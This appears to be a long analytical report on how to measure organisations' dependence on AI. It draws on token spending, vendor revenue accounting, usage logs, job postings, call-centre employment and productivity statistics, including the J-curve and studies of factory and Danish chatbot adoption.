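Even a single firm's spending on AI doesn't measure how much the firm depends on it. The invented insurer's model settles 800 claims a day. If each claim uses 10,000 tokens, the model uses 8 million tokens a day. At $0.56 per million, the average price Ramp's customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic in late October, that costs $4.48 a day, or $134 a month. If the insurer has 200 employees, it spends 67 cents per employee a month. The marketing agency also has 200 employees, half of whom draft with a chatbot. If each license costs $30 a month, the agency spends $15 per employee, 22 times as much. Yet a week without AI would cut the agency's output by about 6% and the insurer's by 70%.

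High spending is better evidence. A company that spends $9,568 per employee on AI every month is unlikely to be doing it for show, because an announcement would be far cheaper. But it may be experimenting or wasting tokens.

### Prices, late data and accounting

The price of AI has been falling quickly, so payment records alone can understate growth in use. Ramp's token figures come from a smaller group of customers who connect their AI accounts to one of its products. Between late September and late October 2026, these customers bought 37.1% more tokens but spent only 8.9% more, so the average price per token fell by about 21% (1.089 ÷ 1.371 ≈ 0.79).

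Token volume has the opposite problem, because some work takes more text. In Anthropic's June data, a work conversation that built an app used more than three times the median number of tokens, and one that produced an explanation used about a fifth of the median. A team that switches from asking for explanations to building apps could use 15 times as many tokens in the same number of conversations. Tokens are also only a rough guide to the value of the work. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about one-twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks.

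Figures for the heaviest spenders also change as late transactions arrive. In September 2026, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that monthly spending per employee in the top 1% had dropped 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Fortune (2026) presented the drop, along with falling prices, as a possible crack in the case for AI. Ramp had warned that its numbers could change, and had just raised its July figure from about $7,400. By late October, its August figure was $8,568. Unless Ramp has since raised its July figure by a similar amount, the drop has become an increase. Forecasts should therefore give little weight to the latest month of such a series.

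AI companies' revenue, another popular measure of demand, can change because of accounting alone. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, its recent sales projected over a year, was $70 billion. The following month, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gave the figure as $50 billion. No customers had left; the $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's accounting method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. When a customer buys through a cloud company that resells the model, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 in revenue and OpenAI's gives $80.

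Both methods comply with US accounting rules, but their figures can't be compared on the same chart. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), published at the start of September, reported that OpenAI was on track to exceed $40 billion in revenue. Someone who plotted five weeks of headline figures, "more than $40 billion," $70 billion and $50 billion, would see revenue appear to rise sharply and then collapse.

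Revenue has other problems as a measure of organizations' use. It includes individuals' subscriptions, and analysts who add companies' revenues together can count the same dollar twice. If a law firm pays $50 for a contract-review tool, and the tool's maker pays $20 of that to a model developer, the two sellers' combined revenue is $70, although the law firm spent only $50.

The biggest sellers also dominate totals. The payment processor Stripe follows almost 20,000 AI businesses that sell through it. Their combined index rose 103% over the year to early November 2026, while the median business grew 41%, according to Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*.

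### Use that the records miss

Relying on one vendor's logs is risky because many firms buy from several. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI. The first two shares add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of the businesses paid both vendors, about half of those that paid for any AI. Customers also move work between vendors quickly, and one that sends its work to Claude for a month looks in OpenAI's logs like one that is giving up on AI. In four weeks, Anthropic's share of the token spending that Ramp tracks rose from 51% to 61%, while OpenAI's fell from 44% to 35%.

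Open-weight models are even harder to track, because anyone can download them. A bank that runs one on its own servers doesn't pay an AI company or appear in any vendor's logs, though it may spend more on hardware or cloud computing. Ramp estimates that 6.4% of the businesses that pay for AI use open models, based on payments to services that route requests to many models. It considers this an overestimate, since the same services also offer closed models. But the method leaves out firms that host a model themselves. These are likely to include banks, hospitals and defense contractors that want to keep their data on their own systems, and some of them may depend heavily on AI.

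The records can also omit models that companies buy through a cloud provider. Anthropic's API figures cover only traffic that customers send to it directly, but a large company that already buys computing from a cloud provider may well get Claude there too.

Payment records can also overstate use, because some organizations pay for licenses that nobody uses. Benaich points out that a payment doesn't establish that anyone is using the product, or that it has reached everyday operations. Usage logs for each customer would correct this, but vendors rarely share them.

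The table shows how the common measures respond when a firm gets exactly as much useful work from AI as before.

| What changes | Active users | Tokens | Payments to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor halves its price per token | No change | No change | Fall |
| A new model writes longer answers | No change | Rise | Rise, if the firm pays by the token |
| The firm switches to another vendor | Fall to zero in the old vendor's logs | Fall to zero in the old vendor's logs | May not change in total |
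| The firm moves to a model on its own servers | Disappear | Disappear | Disappear |
| The firm starts ranking staff by AI use | Rise | Rise | Rise, if the firm pays by the token |

### Staff who inflate the counts

The situation in the last row has already happened. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard ranking employees by token use after some of them raised their rank by giving the AI throwaway tasks. An Amazon executive asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI." People in the industry call using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing." Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens grew 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, but nobody knows how much of that growth came from unnecessary use.

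An employee who wants to look busy can easily inflate token use with an agent, because one short instruction, such as a request to rewrite a large program in another language, can set off hours of computing. With a chatbot, the employee would have to keep typing. Token counts are therefore easier to inflate than the number of days on which a person used AI. The number of customer claims that a model settles is harder to inflate, because employees can't invent customers.

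Companies also change their rules on AI use in response to the bills, which adds another source of error. Uber spent its annual budget for Claude Code in four months and then capped employees' use. A senior executive said it was hard to connect the spending with better features for customers. When a company introduces a cap or removes a leaderboard, its token count may drop sharply without any loss of useful work. An analyst who sees such a drop should check whether the rules changed before concluding that the company depends less on AI.

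### Do businesses use AI when nobody is at work?

Software that calls a model on its own can do so at night and on weekends. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for such use in Ramp's token records. Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Card transactions follow almost the same weekly pattern, with 6.5% on Sundays. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

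The data do put a limit on AI that runs around the clock. Such use would be spread evenly over the week, with a seventh of it, 14.3%, on Sunday. If *u* is the part of all tokens that comes from round-the-clock use, and *s* is Sunday's share of everything else, then

Sunday's share = *u* ÷ 7 + (1 − *u*) × *s*.

Sunday's share is 6.3%, so *u* is at most 7 × 6.3%, or 44%, which assumes employees' own use stops entirely on Sundays. If 3% of their use falls on a Sunday, *u* is 29%. The records therefore rule out most tokens coming from agents that never stop, but well over a quarter could, so "no sign" is too strong.

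The test also doesn't work for much of the AI that companies depend on, because automated work often happens during business hours. A fraud model runs when customers pay, and an insurer's model runs when claims arrive. If every business put a model into its payment process, token use would follow the pattern of card transactions, which is what Stevens found. Employees using chatbots during the working week would produce a similar pattern, and weekly totals can't distinguish the two.

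The fall from 9.8% to 6.3% doesn't mean that unattended use shrank, either. If total use tripled in that time, Sunday use nearly doubled, while weekday use grew faster.

### Log patterns that suggest integration

A company's own logs, or a vendor's logs for one customer, can show much more than a weekly total, including what triggers an API call, whose account makes it, how often it happens and where the answer goes. Scheduled calls with no person present come closest to direct evidence of integration.

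| Pattern in the log | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A new claim or payment triggers the call | The AI is a step in the process | The firm may be testing it alongside the old method |
| A software account makes the call, not an employee's | Nobody has to choose to use it | An employee's side project may run the same way |
| The instructions stay the same while the data change | The firm has settled on a procedure | A program may repeat a task that nobody needs |
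| The number of calls rises and falls with the number of cases | The AI handles real business | A tool that staff open for every case looks similar |
| Another system acts on the answer at once | Work moves on without a person | Staff may review or reverse the result later |

None of these patterns is sufficient alone. Many companies have a program that generates a nightly report and emails it to people who delete it. If that program calls a model, it satisfies the first three rows, with a schedule as its trigger, even though the company would lose nothing if it stopped. The last row best excludes this case, because a system that pays a claim based on the model's answer is using that answer.

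The best single number is coverage, the share of all cases in a process that pass through the AI. To calculate it, the analyst matches the AI's logs to the company's record of its cases. For the insurer, coverage is 800 claims out of 1,000, or 80%. Coverage of 3% suggests a pilot, while coverage near 100% suggests that the AI is the default. Unlike token counts, coverage doesn't change when prices drop or answers get longer, and staff can't raise it with throwaway tasks. For part of this work, Young mentions process mining, an established method that reconstructs how a company actually works from the events its software records.

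Coverage can be measured only where work comes in countable cases, and much office work does not. Anthropic's study of its own workforce used other measures. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The ratio alone is weak evidence of how deeply the company uses AI, because one person can run many agents at once and an agent's hour may produce nothing. But the researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools. They report more code per person, more sales closed per salesperson and more contracts processed.

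Anthropic sells these agents and is very unlike a typical employer, so its numbers don't carry over to other firms. But any company that keeps records of finished work can use the same method and check whether output rises along with AI use, which is more informative than counting agent hours or tokens.

Outsiders almost never see records at this level, because vendors publish averages over thousands of customers and companies treat their own logs as confidential. A forecaster who can ask a company for data only once should request monthly figures for its three largest processes, showing coverage and the number of cases that staff reversed.

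## What can job postings reveal about deployment?

Job advertisements are public, so they can reveal AI projects to outsiders, who rarely see a company's logs. The invented insurer, for example, needed someone to connect its model to the claims system before the model could settle a claim. If the insurer advertised for that person, the advertisement may have revealed the project before any press release did. Old advertisements also survive, so researchers can study years in which no survey covered AI.

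### From advertisement to adoption rate

Turning advertisements into an adoption rate takes four steps: collecting them, finding those that concern AI, matching them to employers and calculating a share.

Many economists get job postings from Lightcast, a data company that collects them from more than 65,000 online sources, according to the Federal Reserve note *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026). Because Lightcast covers only jobs posted online, it underrepresents farming, construction and personal services, as the Dallas Fed points out. Some researchers, as in *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), exclude postings from staffing agencies, which usually advertise work at other firms.

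A program finds AI job postings by searching for terms on a list. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, has used a list of 591 terms. Any such list will misclassify some postings. Indeed's regular AI tracker counts "data science," so it may include a vacancy for a statistician. Indeed Hiring Lab left Italy out of a study of job titles because "ai" is an ordinary word in Italian. Lightcast updates its list of AI skills every year, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*, so some of an increase in AI postings may come from changes to the list. A language model can avoid some of these errors by reading the whole posting, though it makes other errors.

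After matching advertisements to employers, the researcher has to choose what to divide by what. Indeed has published three different shares for the United States:

- 5.4% of all advertisements contained AI terms at the end of April 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026);
- 5.7% of firms had at least one such advertisement in November 2025;
- among those firms, an average of 41% of advertisements mentioned AI.

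The 41% doesn't necessarily indicate heavy use, because a firm whose only advertisement mentions AI scores 100% and counts as much as a firm with thousands of advertisements. Liu and Webber found that advertisements requiring experience with AI or machine learning made up 8.6% of the total at firms that had ever posted one.

The share of firms with at least one AI advertisement depends on how many advertisements each firm posts. If 1% of every firm's advertisements mentioned AI, a firm with ten would have about a 10% chance of counting as an adopter, and a firm with 500 would have a 99% chance. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that the share is 1.3% among the third of firms with the fewest advertisements, 11.1% among the third with the most, and 49.9% among the top 1%. Some of that difference would appear even if large and small firms used AI equally.

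The share of job advertisements that mention AI can also rise because other hiring falls. On the Australian job site SEEK, advertisements mentioning AI skills grew 72.6% in the year to October 2026 while all advertisements fell 6.4%, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK's new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. The share mentioning AI skills therefore rose by about 84% (1.726 ÷ 0.936 ≈ 1.84).

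### Building AI, integrating it and using it

An advertisement that mentions AI may describe one of three kinds of work, and they say different things about the employer.

| Work | Example | What it suggests about the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI | Train a model to predict the cost of claims | It develops AI, perhaps only to sell |
| Integrating AI | Connect a language model to the claims system | It is changing a process, or plans to |
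| Using AI | Draft letters to claimants with a chatbot | Staff have access, and managers expect them to use it |

Most published counts of AI job postings combine jobs that build AI with jobs that use it. Indeed Hiring Lab sorted postings that mentioned AI from July 2024 to June 2025 by context, and its largest category, at 52%, covered both building AI and using it directly. About a quarter gave no clear context, such as one that only called the employer "an AI-first company." Another 14% described AI that the employer used to recruit. In food preparation, recruitment accounted for 95% of AI mentions, so a rise in restaurant postings that mention AI could mean that chatbots are handling job applications, with no change in kitchen work.

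Job titles are a stricter test, since an employer has to choose to put AI there. In the first quarter of 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab found 822 American job titles to which at least five advertisements had added AI, compared with 264 four years earlier. Of the 822, 63% were outside tech. An advertisement for a "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)" is decent evidence that a clinic uses AI to write its notes, but "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included" could be a sales pitch to applicants.

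Job advertisements that name a product are easier to check against the employer's purchases. Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* reported in October 2026 that mentions of Claude on SEEK rose 274% in one quarter. But without the number of advertisements, we can't tell whether that growth started from a very small base.

### Finding firms by their integrators

In the 2010s, firms that wanted AI often had to build it, so job postings for AI specialists were a reasonable guide to AI use. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) summarizes two influential studies of that period. Acemoglu and co-authors (2022) used US job postings from 2010 to 2018 and found lower hiring at establishments more exposed to AI, but no detectable effect at the level of occupations or industries. Babina and co-authors (2024) combined job postings with résumés and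 found that firms investing in AI grew faster in sales and employment.

Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for firms that were putting generative AI into their work by searching job postings for "integrators," people hired to do this. A keyword search narrowed 198.8 million US postings made since September 2021 to 603,152, and a language model classified 131,845 of those as seeking an integrator. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 firms studied were adopters, which is 3.7% of the firms but 16% of their total employment.

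The language model's instructions were looser than the definition because they covered any job building or operating language-model systems, whether or not the employer used the system itself. A software company adding a chatbot to a product it sells would therefore qualify even if its own staff worked as before. About half of the adopters were in information or professional services, where such companies are common. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that they also counted firms that install AI for clients, but think these firms very likely use it too.

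The study then followed each firm's staff through LinkedIn profiles collected by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment did not show a similar decline. The drop in junior employment came mainly from slower hiring rather than more departures.

The timing makes it harder to argue that AI took over junior work. Some 95% of the "adopters" had not yet posted an integrator advertisement when the decline began, since about 30 firms a month, or roughly 500 in all, posted their first before 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, but say they can't test this with their data. A separate analysis that dates each firm's adoption from its first integrator advertisement is more persuasive. It shows no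 significant difference in junior employment in the two years before the advertisement and an 8% decline two years after. But firms that hire integrators may differ from others in ways that also affect how many junior workers they want.

Another way of identifying adopters gives the opposite result. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, used payments recorded by Ramp to date adoption at 21,559 firms, and staffing data from Revelio Labs with the same definition of entry-level jobs. Over two years, entry-level employment rose 12% at the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee, compared with similar spenders that had not yet adopted. The gains were mostly at information firms, and a company that has just raised money may buy AI and hire people at the same time. The three work at Ramp and Revelio Labs, which both sell to businesses. Neither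 result is a safe estimate of AI's effect on junior jobs in general, and a forecaster who quotes one should state how the study identified adopters.

### How much adoption the advertisements miss

Like Li's measure of AI staffing, job postings miss firms that buy a finished product. They also miss firms that retrain their staff, so rates based on postings are low.

| Evidence of adoption | Share of US firms |
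|---|---|
| At least one integrator advertisement by March 2025 (Hosseini and Lichtinger) | 3.7% |
| At least one advertisement requiring AI skills in 2025 (Liu and Webber) | 5.5% |
| At least one advertisement mentioning AI, November 2025 (Indeed Hiring Lab) | 5.7% |
| An integrator advertisement, or a worker who describes integrating AI (Hosseini and Lichtinger) | 13.6% |
| A yes to the Census Bureau's question about any business function, late 2025 | 17% |

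When Hosseini and Lichtinger searched workers' own job descriptions on LinkedIn as well as job advertisements, the share of firms they identified as integrating AI rose from 3.7% to 13.6%, or 38,441 firms. Advertisements alone had identified only 27% of these firms. The share that advertisements miss is probably even larger, because only 42% of the LinkedIn positions had any description.

The same figures give a rough idea of how many vacancies went unfilled. According to the study, workers' descriptions added 34,387 firms, but that would make the total 44,820. If 34,387 is instead the number of all firms with such a worker, 6,379 firms appear in both groups, and about four in ten firms that advertised for an integrator had no worker who described the job. Some of those firms may never have filled the post, and others probably hired people who left their profiles blank.

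Plans to adopt AI can grow without any change in job postings. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment with German tax advisers, those who received information about automation became more likely to plan to adopt AI, but no more likely to post a vacancy in the following months.

Posting-based measures can also fall while use grows. Indeed's share of advertisements mentioning AI peaked in early 2022, fell as tech hiring slowed, and started rising again only in mid-2023, months after ChatGPT had come into wide use. Counts of new advertisements for integrators could also fall as integration becomes common. If software suppliers make models easy to connect, firms will stop advertising for people to connect them. A firm may also stop advertising because it has finished integrating AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger avoid this problem by never removing a firm from their list of adopters, but this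 means the list can't show when a firm gives up on AI.

Researchers have checked posting measures against other records. At the firms Hosseini and Lichtinger classified as adopters, the share of workers' profiles mentioning generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points between early 2021 and late 2024, compared with 0.7 points at other firms. This supports the measure, though some of those workers may be the integrators the firms had just hired. *Organizational Technology Ladders* finds that in industries where job advertisements mention generative AI more, earnings calls also include more discussion of using it. This is weaker support because employers choose what to say in both.

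It would be better to compare job postings with surveys or payments. Yu and colleagues did this for their grades of companies' annual reports, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the Census survey across industries and, in 2025, 0.87 with Ramp's payments across sectors. But almost any measure that ranks software companies above restaurants will correlate well across industries or sectors. To justify using job postings to classify individual firms, researchers would have to check them against the same firms' payments or logs.

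### Ontario's disclosure rule

Since January 2026, employers in Ontario with at least 25 staff have had to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants (Wilson, 2026, *Ontario*). The share of Ontario advertisements mentioning AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. In the rest of Canada it rose from 4% to 12%, partly because large employers used the same wording everywhere.

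Indeed Hiring Lab says its tracker there now mainly measures AI in recruitment, so anyone who read the chart without knowing about the law would wrongly conclude that demand for AI skills had tripled in seven months. Many of these employers had probably used such tools for some time but had no reason to mention them. For this one application, a legal duty to disclose produced better evidence of deployment than voluntary wording had, and similar duties could do the same for other applications.

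### Duties, teams and jobs nobody refills

A change in what an employer asks for can reveal more about deployment than the word "AI" in a posting. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) distinguishes between firms hiring for different jobs and firms changing the tasks within comparable jobs. The insurer might stop advertising for claims handlers, or it might keep advertising for them but replace "decide claims" with "review claims the model could not settle." The new wording would be good evidence of integration even if the posting didn't name a technology.

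Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for changes in job tasks by using a language model to match 355,013 advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. After ChatGPT's release, firms that adopted AIListed fewer tasks that AI can do in their advertisements for junior staff, relative to other firms, but not in those for senior staff. The result for junior staff is only marginally significant, and an employer can delete a task from an advertisement without changing the job.

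Changes in team structure over time are another clue. Juniors made up 41% of staff at the adopting firms and 55% elsewhere, but these are averages over a period that began in 2015, so a team with few juniors doesn't show that AI replaced them. It would be more informative to find a department processing as many claims as before with fewer handlers per supervisor.

Leaving jobs unfilled can shrink a team quickly. If a fifth of a 100-person team leaves each year and nobody replaces them, 64 remain after two years. An analyst can calculate the ratio of hires to departures in each role, but a low ratio has many possible causes. Evidence from job advertisements is mixed. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, found little sign of a distinct AI-driven fall in demand for exposed occupations, while the Dallas Fed found lower demand in Texas for occupations that AI can automate.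 Both compared occupations, so neither shows which firms had deployed AI.

A series of job postings from one firm is stronger evidence than any single posting. Suppose an insurer advertises for someone to connect a model to its claims system, then posts no vacancies for claims handlers for a year, and then seeks a reviewer for difficult cases. An outsider could reasonably infer that the model now decides ordinary claims. If the insurer keeps recruiting people who can decide claims by hand, it also keeps some of its ability to work without the model.

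### Call centers

Answering customers' questions is among the easiest work for language models to take over, so their deployment may show up in call center employment. Revelio Labs reported in October 2026, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

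A fall of about 5% may look too small for deep deployment, but the number of staff a call center needs is a product:

staff = inquiries × share left to people × time per inquiry.

Suppose customers make 25% more inquiries than in 2023, AI resolves 30% of them, and the rest take staff 8% longer on average because AI handles the easier ones. The center then needs 1.25 × 0.70 × 1.08 = 0.945 times as many staff as in 2023, a reduction of 5.5%. If the AI failed, those staff could do about 76% of the work (0.945 ÷ 1.25), assuming the average inquiry is as hard as in 2023. Dependence would be 24%, more than four times the fall in headcount.

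The same fall could occur without AI if customers made 5.5% fewer inquiries, perhaps because companies had improved their websites. Moving jobs abroad would explain losses in rich countries but shouldn't reduce the world total. The measured total might still fall, because Revelio Labs relies on online profiles, and workers in the countries gaining jobs may be less likely to have them. The company weights its data to correct for such differences, but an error of a few percent would matter here.

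The Philippines, a major center of the industry, is still adding jobs. Contact centers and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to an industry association figure reported in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). That is about 3% of the sector's workforce that year, which Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* puts at 2 million, nearly double the 2016 number. The association's figure covers more than call centers, and employment can grow in one country while the world total falls.

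AI may even be helping the Philippines gain work. Fortune (2026) describes research that found automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. It also quotes an economist who thinks AI could similarly make it easier to trade labor across countries. Others in the article expect AI's weaknesses to keep call centers in business. A Philippine center could therefore be hiring because it uses AI heavily or because its clients have found that AI doesn't work well enough.

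To tell these explanations apart, an analyst needs the number of inquiries, the share that AI resolves without a person, and the staff time spent on the rest. Job postings can help when companies keep those figures private. If the duties in new postings include taking over conversations that a chatbot couldn't finish, the center has probably built AI into its service, whether its headcount is rising or falling.

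## Why does productivity data lag, and what does the lag show?

A call center that answers more inquiries with fewer staff has raised its labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. If enough employers did the same, the gain would eventually appear in national statistics. US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That matches its average rate since 1947. Organizations could still be using AI deeply, because a new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it, and an organization can depend on a tool that never raises it.

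### How investment can look like falling productivity

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) studies general purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which spread through the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. To benefit from one, a company usually has to redesign its processes, reorganize its data and train its staff. This work has lasting value, like a new machine, but statisticians mostly treat it as a running cost because it does not appear as an asset on the company's balance sheet.

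The productivity J-curve is a dip in measured productivity followed by an overshoot. While employees are redesigning processes, they make fewer of the products that statisticians count, so the company looks less productive. Later the new processes help the company produce more, and it seems to get the extra output without any extra input.

The accounting uses total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much a firm produces from its labor and capital together. Statisticians calculate TFP growth as the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital cannot explain, so uncounted labor, capital or output distorts it. When companies build capital that nobody counts, the error is

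measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (*rK* ÷ *Y*) × *g*ₖ − (*zI* ÷ *Y*) × *g*ᵢ,

where

- *Y* is the output that statisticians measure;
- *K* is the stock of uncounted capital, such as redesigned processes, and *r* is what each unit of it earns in a year;
- *I* is the year's new uncounted investment, and *z* is the price of each unit;
- *g*ₖ and *g*ᵢ are the growth rates of *K* and *I*.

Early on, investment grows quickly while the stock it builds is still small, so measured productivity growth is too low. Once investment levels off or falls, the stock still adds to output, and measured growth is too high. If investment and the stock eventually grow at the same steady rate, the error disappears.

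Suppose a team of 100 people produces 100 units of output a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the process around AI. Each person-year of redesign reduces output by one unit (*z* = 1) and afterwards adds 0.3 units a year (*r* = 0.3). Nothing wears out, and the number of staff and the counted equipment stay the same.

| Year | People redesigning the process (*I*) | Uncounted capital in use (*K*) | Measured output (*Y*) | Measured TFP growth |
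|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 90 | −10.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 93 | +3.3% |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 106 | +14.0% |

True TFP growth is zero throughout, because the extra output in years 3 and 4 comes from capital the team built. In the formula, a share multiplied by a growth rate equals a change divided by output, so the error is (*r* × change in *K* − *z* × change in *I*) ÷ the previous year's *Y*. For year 4, that is (0.3 × 10 + 1 × 10) ÷ 93, or 14.0%.

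Ten of the 13 units gained in year 4 come from people returning to their usual work. A sudden rise in measured productivity can therefore reflect the end of a project more than any improvement in the AI. The lasting gain over year 1 is 6%, and the team needs almost three years at that level to make up the 17 units it lost.

The dip is smaller if some of the work is programming, because US statisticians have counted software as investment since 1999, including software that companies write for themselves. They would record a new claims program as an asset, but not the weeks that claims handlers spend learning to use it.

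Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) used share prices to estimate how much capital goes uncounted. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the excess may reflect processes and skills that its accounts leave out. They found that counting the intangible capital that accompanied computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017.

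In the 2018 version, the researchers also asked whether AI could explain the slowdown in US economic growth, from 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17% in 2010–2017. For 2017, that explanation would have required $107 billion of uncounted investment, or between $2.70 and $4.10 for every dollar that companies visibly invested in AI. The researchers considered this plausible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when companies spent far less on AI.

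The method assumes that investors value companies correctly. If enthusiasm for AI pushes up share prices, the calculation counts the increase as capital, so a forecaster who suspects a bubble should correct for this before applying the method to 2026.

### Electricity and computers

The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay when factories adopted electric power. At first, many owners used an electric motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The larger gains came roughly a generation later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the work.

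The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Highfill and Samuels (2026) recount in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology had contributed substantially to growth. By then companies were making and using more information technology, and statisticians had improved how they measured its prices and counted software.

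This precedent is a reason to be patient with the data, but it does not show that using a technology eventually raises productivity everywhere. The gains economists agree on came largely from producing computers and investing in them. Economists found little evidence that the companies using computers benefited beyond the return on the equipment itself. Such delays also have no fixed length that a forecaster could apply to AI. Companies can start using a chatbot without rebuilding a factory, though reorganizing a claims department around one may still take years.

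### AI in American factories

The best firm-level evidence of a J-curve for AI comes from manufacturing before ChatGPT. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants, 22.8% of which used any AI in 2021. The systems included machine vision, which inspects products through cameras, and software that forecasts sales or plans maintenance.

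*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by the same team, combines the plants' answers into an index of AI use and compares it with the plants' financial records. It also follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, assuming that none used AI at the start. The table shows the difference in TFP associated with one standard deviation more AI use, which is a typical difference between plants or firms.

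| Comparison | Difference in TFP |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021 with similar size, industry, equipment and management | 1.3% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |
| Plants in 2021 whose AI use hinged on having the expertise | 44% lower |

The 44% loss describes only the plants that would adopt AI if they had the expertise but not otherwise, about 3% of the sample, so it is not a good estimate for a typical adopter. These plants tended to have less of their information in digital form, so they may well have struggled more than most. The estimate comes from comparing plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. The barrier changed AI use by only about 8%, so the method scales up a modest difference between the two groups into a very large loss, and it would magnify any bias in the comparison by the same factor. All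 three results show lower early productivity, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

Later results were better. Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 had grown faster in sales, employment and output per worker. Firms with AI use one standard deviation higher had 0.8% more employment growth over the four years, while employment across manufacturing fell 1.5%. But the comparison leaves out firms that closed. If AI projects helped put some of the weakest adopters out of business, the survivors' average would improve even if AI had done nothing for them.

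Younger firms fared better, as did firms trying to grow through new products and markets. Firms trying to grow by cutting costs did not see the same benefit. Plants that made a few products in large volumes also lost less, probably because prediction software works better when production is predictable.

Plants at least 25 years old had the largest losses. When they used more AI, they dropped established management practices, such as making sure production workers knew their targets and reviewed performance figures. The researchers calculate that dropping these practices accounts for about half of the TFP loss at older plants.

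These losses were at least partly real. In the worked example, the team's total output never falls, because redesign work replaces ordinary work of equal value. The factories, by contrast, accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff, which suggests that AI disrupted production. McElheran and colleagues (2026) still attributed the losses to costly adjustment as well as mismeasurement in the version they presented in July.

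The data do not record when each plant adopted AI, so they cannot show how long after adoption the recovery came. They also end before generative AI could have had much effect, which makes them a poor basis for predicting when companies that bought chatbots in 2025 will see a gain.

### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

For chatbots, the most detailed evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to government records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported that chatbots saved users an average of 3% of their time, a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. It found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out effects larger than 1%.

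*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revision of their earlier study, uses answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots could readily affect, including accounting, teaching and software development. The study compares how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for chatbot users and non-users, and for workplaces that did and did not encourage use. The average effects are still close to zero two years after the release, though the new version rules out only effects above 2%.

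Light use cannot fully explain this. The revised summary of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports the same result for early adopters, intensive users and workplaces that had invested substantially. Employers greatly affected how much workers used chatbots. Where employers did nothing, 41% of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and trained staff, 93% had tried one, 28% used one daily, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

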